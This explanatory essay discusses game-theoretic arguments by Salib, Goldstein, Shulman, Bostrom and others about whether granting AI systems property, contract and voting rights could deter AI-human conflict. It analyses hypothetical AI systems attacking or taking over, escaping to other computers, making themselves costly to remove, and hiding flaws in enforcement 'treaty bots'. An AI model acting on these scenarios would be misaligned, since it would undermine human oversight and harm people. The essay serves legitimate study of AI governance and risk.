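This is a stag hunt, so each side will still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early, while humans could still exploit AI systems safely, would show that humans intended to trade. They also cite evidence that commerce reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace.

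### When would trade stop protecting humans?

The figure of 1,667 trades depends on an odd assumption. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned by trading. After enough trades, an attack can therefore never pay. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier gains, so only the trade it expected in future would discourage it. If every trade had a probability e of being the last, peace would require:

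3 / e > 5,000

Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more trades, but if e were above 0.06 percent, no number of trades would be enough.

They do recognise that cooperation depends on the relationship having no fixed end. If both sides knew the date of their last trade, each would want to attack just before it. Expecting this, each would try to attack before the other did, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier trade, so they would never cooperate at all.

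Like Goldstein's theory of war, the argument for rights does not cover AI systems that need nothing from humans and could defeat them while losing almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein write that rights would make no difference in that case: "We are dead either way." In Mohseni's model, the argument fails earlier, once trade is worth less to the AI than the resources humans need. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to last longer if an AI is short of chips than if it is short of energy, because people can work without using up AI chips.

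Rights could also make a later war worse, because an AI could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, reproduce freely or keep their activities private. They would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, and might require them to report how they used their computing power. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt humans.

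They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that moderately powerful AI systems would otherwise almost certainly fight humans. If humans could have kept control without granting rights, giving those systems property could create a new danger.

### Extending the games

Later versions of these games change who the players are and how much they depend on each other. The payoffs are again invented:

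| Players | Each side's payoff from peace | AI's payoff from attacking alone | Human side's payoff from attacking alone | Is peace stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity and an AI, moderate dependence | 3,500 | 4,000 | 3,000 | no |
| Humanity and an AI, deep dependence | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | yes, with trust |
| A laboratory and its new AI | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | yes, with trust |
| A laboratory and an AI that can survive elsewhere | 4,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | no |

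In the first game, humans would prefer peace, but they attack because they can see that the AI will. Deeper dependence gives both sides a reason to hold back. The last two games show how this protection could disappear as an AI finds other computers to run on.

Another version gives a government and an AI a third choice. The government promises the AI a growing supply of computing power and perhaps 15 percent of the seats in the legislature, and designs data centres to need human workers. The AI makes itself so useful that removing it would be expensive. If both make this choice, each gets 4,800, the highest payoff in the game. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by stopping alone. Better robots could also make the human workers unnecessary, and a later government could withdraw the promises.

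### Sharing a society with minds that can multiply

Contract rights don't settle who may vote or claim welfare, and digital minds could strain both systems by copying themselves. Suppose a country pays each of its 50 million people $20,000 a year, or $1 trillion in all. If 950 million digital minds gained an equal claim to the same money, everyone would get $1,000. Digital minds might live on that, but humans could not. A political party could also win an election by copying its digital supporters.

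Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules for digital minds by asking whether they would be acceptable for humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how often they did it. Parents might have to deposit enough money to support each child, or obtain a permit under a quota. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies. Similar rules for digital minds need not be unfair discrimination, because they would respond to what those minds could do. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either regulate this or change the rule of one person, one vote.

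Shulman and Bostrom are more optimistic about dividing wealth. They consider giving 99.99 percent of all resources to digital minds that could benefit enormously, and 0.01 percent to humans. Digital minds might make the world so rich that humans would find their 0.01 percent at least 90 percent as good as having everything. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that one could argue for letting existing humanity control about 10 percent. Either share could make people very rich, so the exact percentage may matter less than whether digital minds would respect the agreed division.

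Humans might not need votes to keep their property. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreigners and foreign companies often have secure contract rights without full political rights, because governments that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trade. Humans could have a similar position in a society run by digital minds, but only while the digital minds found it worthwhile to trade with them.

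### Giving control away

Humans could also lose control by voluntarily granting digital minds freedom. Some digital minds might be content to serve their owners, but brain emulations would probably want to run their own lives, since most people do. Some customers might find a willing servant unconvincing as a friend, so companies might also build digital companions that want freedom.

People who came to see digital minds as persons might feel obliged to pay them, let them own property and eventually let them vote. Courts could begin granting such rights by applying existing laws, before any parliament had considered the consequences. Taking the rights back would be difficult, and digital minds could become a majority of voters without threatening anyone. Surveyed experts expected about a third of citizens to support civil rights for digital minds within ten years of their creation.

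Even digital minds with entirely human values might then decide that humans used too many resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. Human voters already refuse to pay for some costly medical treatments, and digital voters might similarly refuse to support ordinary human lives. But they might also value humans as ancestors, or respect the rights of people who had treated them well.

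Free digital minds might not become rich. If anyone could copy a good worker, competition might push wages down to the cost of running a computer. Votes would probably give digital minds power more directly, which is a reason to grant contract rights and voting rights separately. Separate territory, which Goldstein suggests as a way to confine a war, would also stop digital minds from outvoting humans. They might govern themselves in space while humans governed Earth, but humans would still need them to respect the border.

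### Who would enforce the law?

Once humans could no longer enforce the law against digital minds, other digital minds would have to do it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrusted each other could build one together and keep it simple enough for both to understand. But digital minds more capable than humans might hide a flaw in it that humans could not find. Humans could instead design the bot themselves and let the digital minds inspect it. That would fail if humans could not build one strong enough to enforce the agreement.

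Shulman and Bostrom also propose creating enough digital minds committed to protecting humans that they would always be a large majority. These minds would have to pass that commitment on to each new generation. They would reliably enforce the kind of law Hanson describes, but somebody would first have to solve much of the alignment problem. The proposal also raises a moral objection, because many people would be uneasy about engineering children to support their parents' privileges. Bostrom and Shulman don't think designing AI systems with particular motives is generally wrong, though they think some ways of doing it would be.

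The protection would have to be extremely durable, because political change could speed up along with thought. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose that a society has one such upheaval every hundred years. If digital minds ran 1,000 times faster than humans and their politics kept pace, they would have one about every five weeks. A person with 50 years left to live would face 500. If human property survived each upheaval with a probability of 99 percent, the chance that it survived them all would be:

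0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

Humans would have a 90 percent chance of keeping their property only if the risk of losing it in each upheaval were no more than about 1 in 4,700. Politics probably wouldn't move that fast, because construction and other physical work would slow it down, but even at ten times human speed a person would face five upheavals in 50 years.
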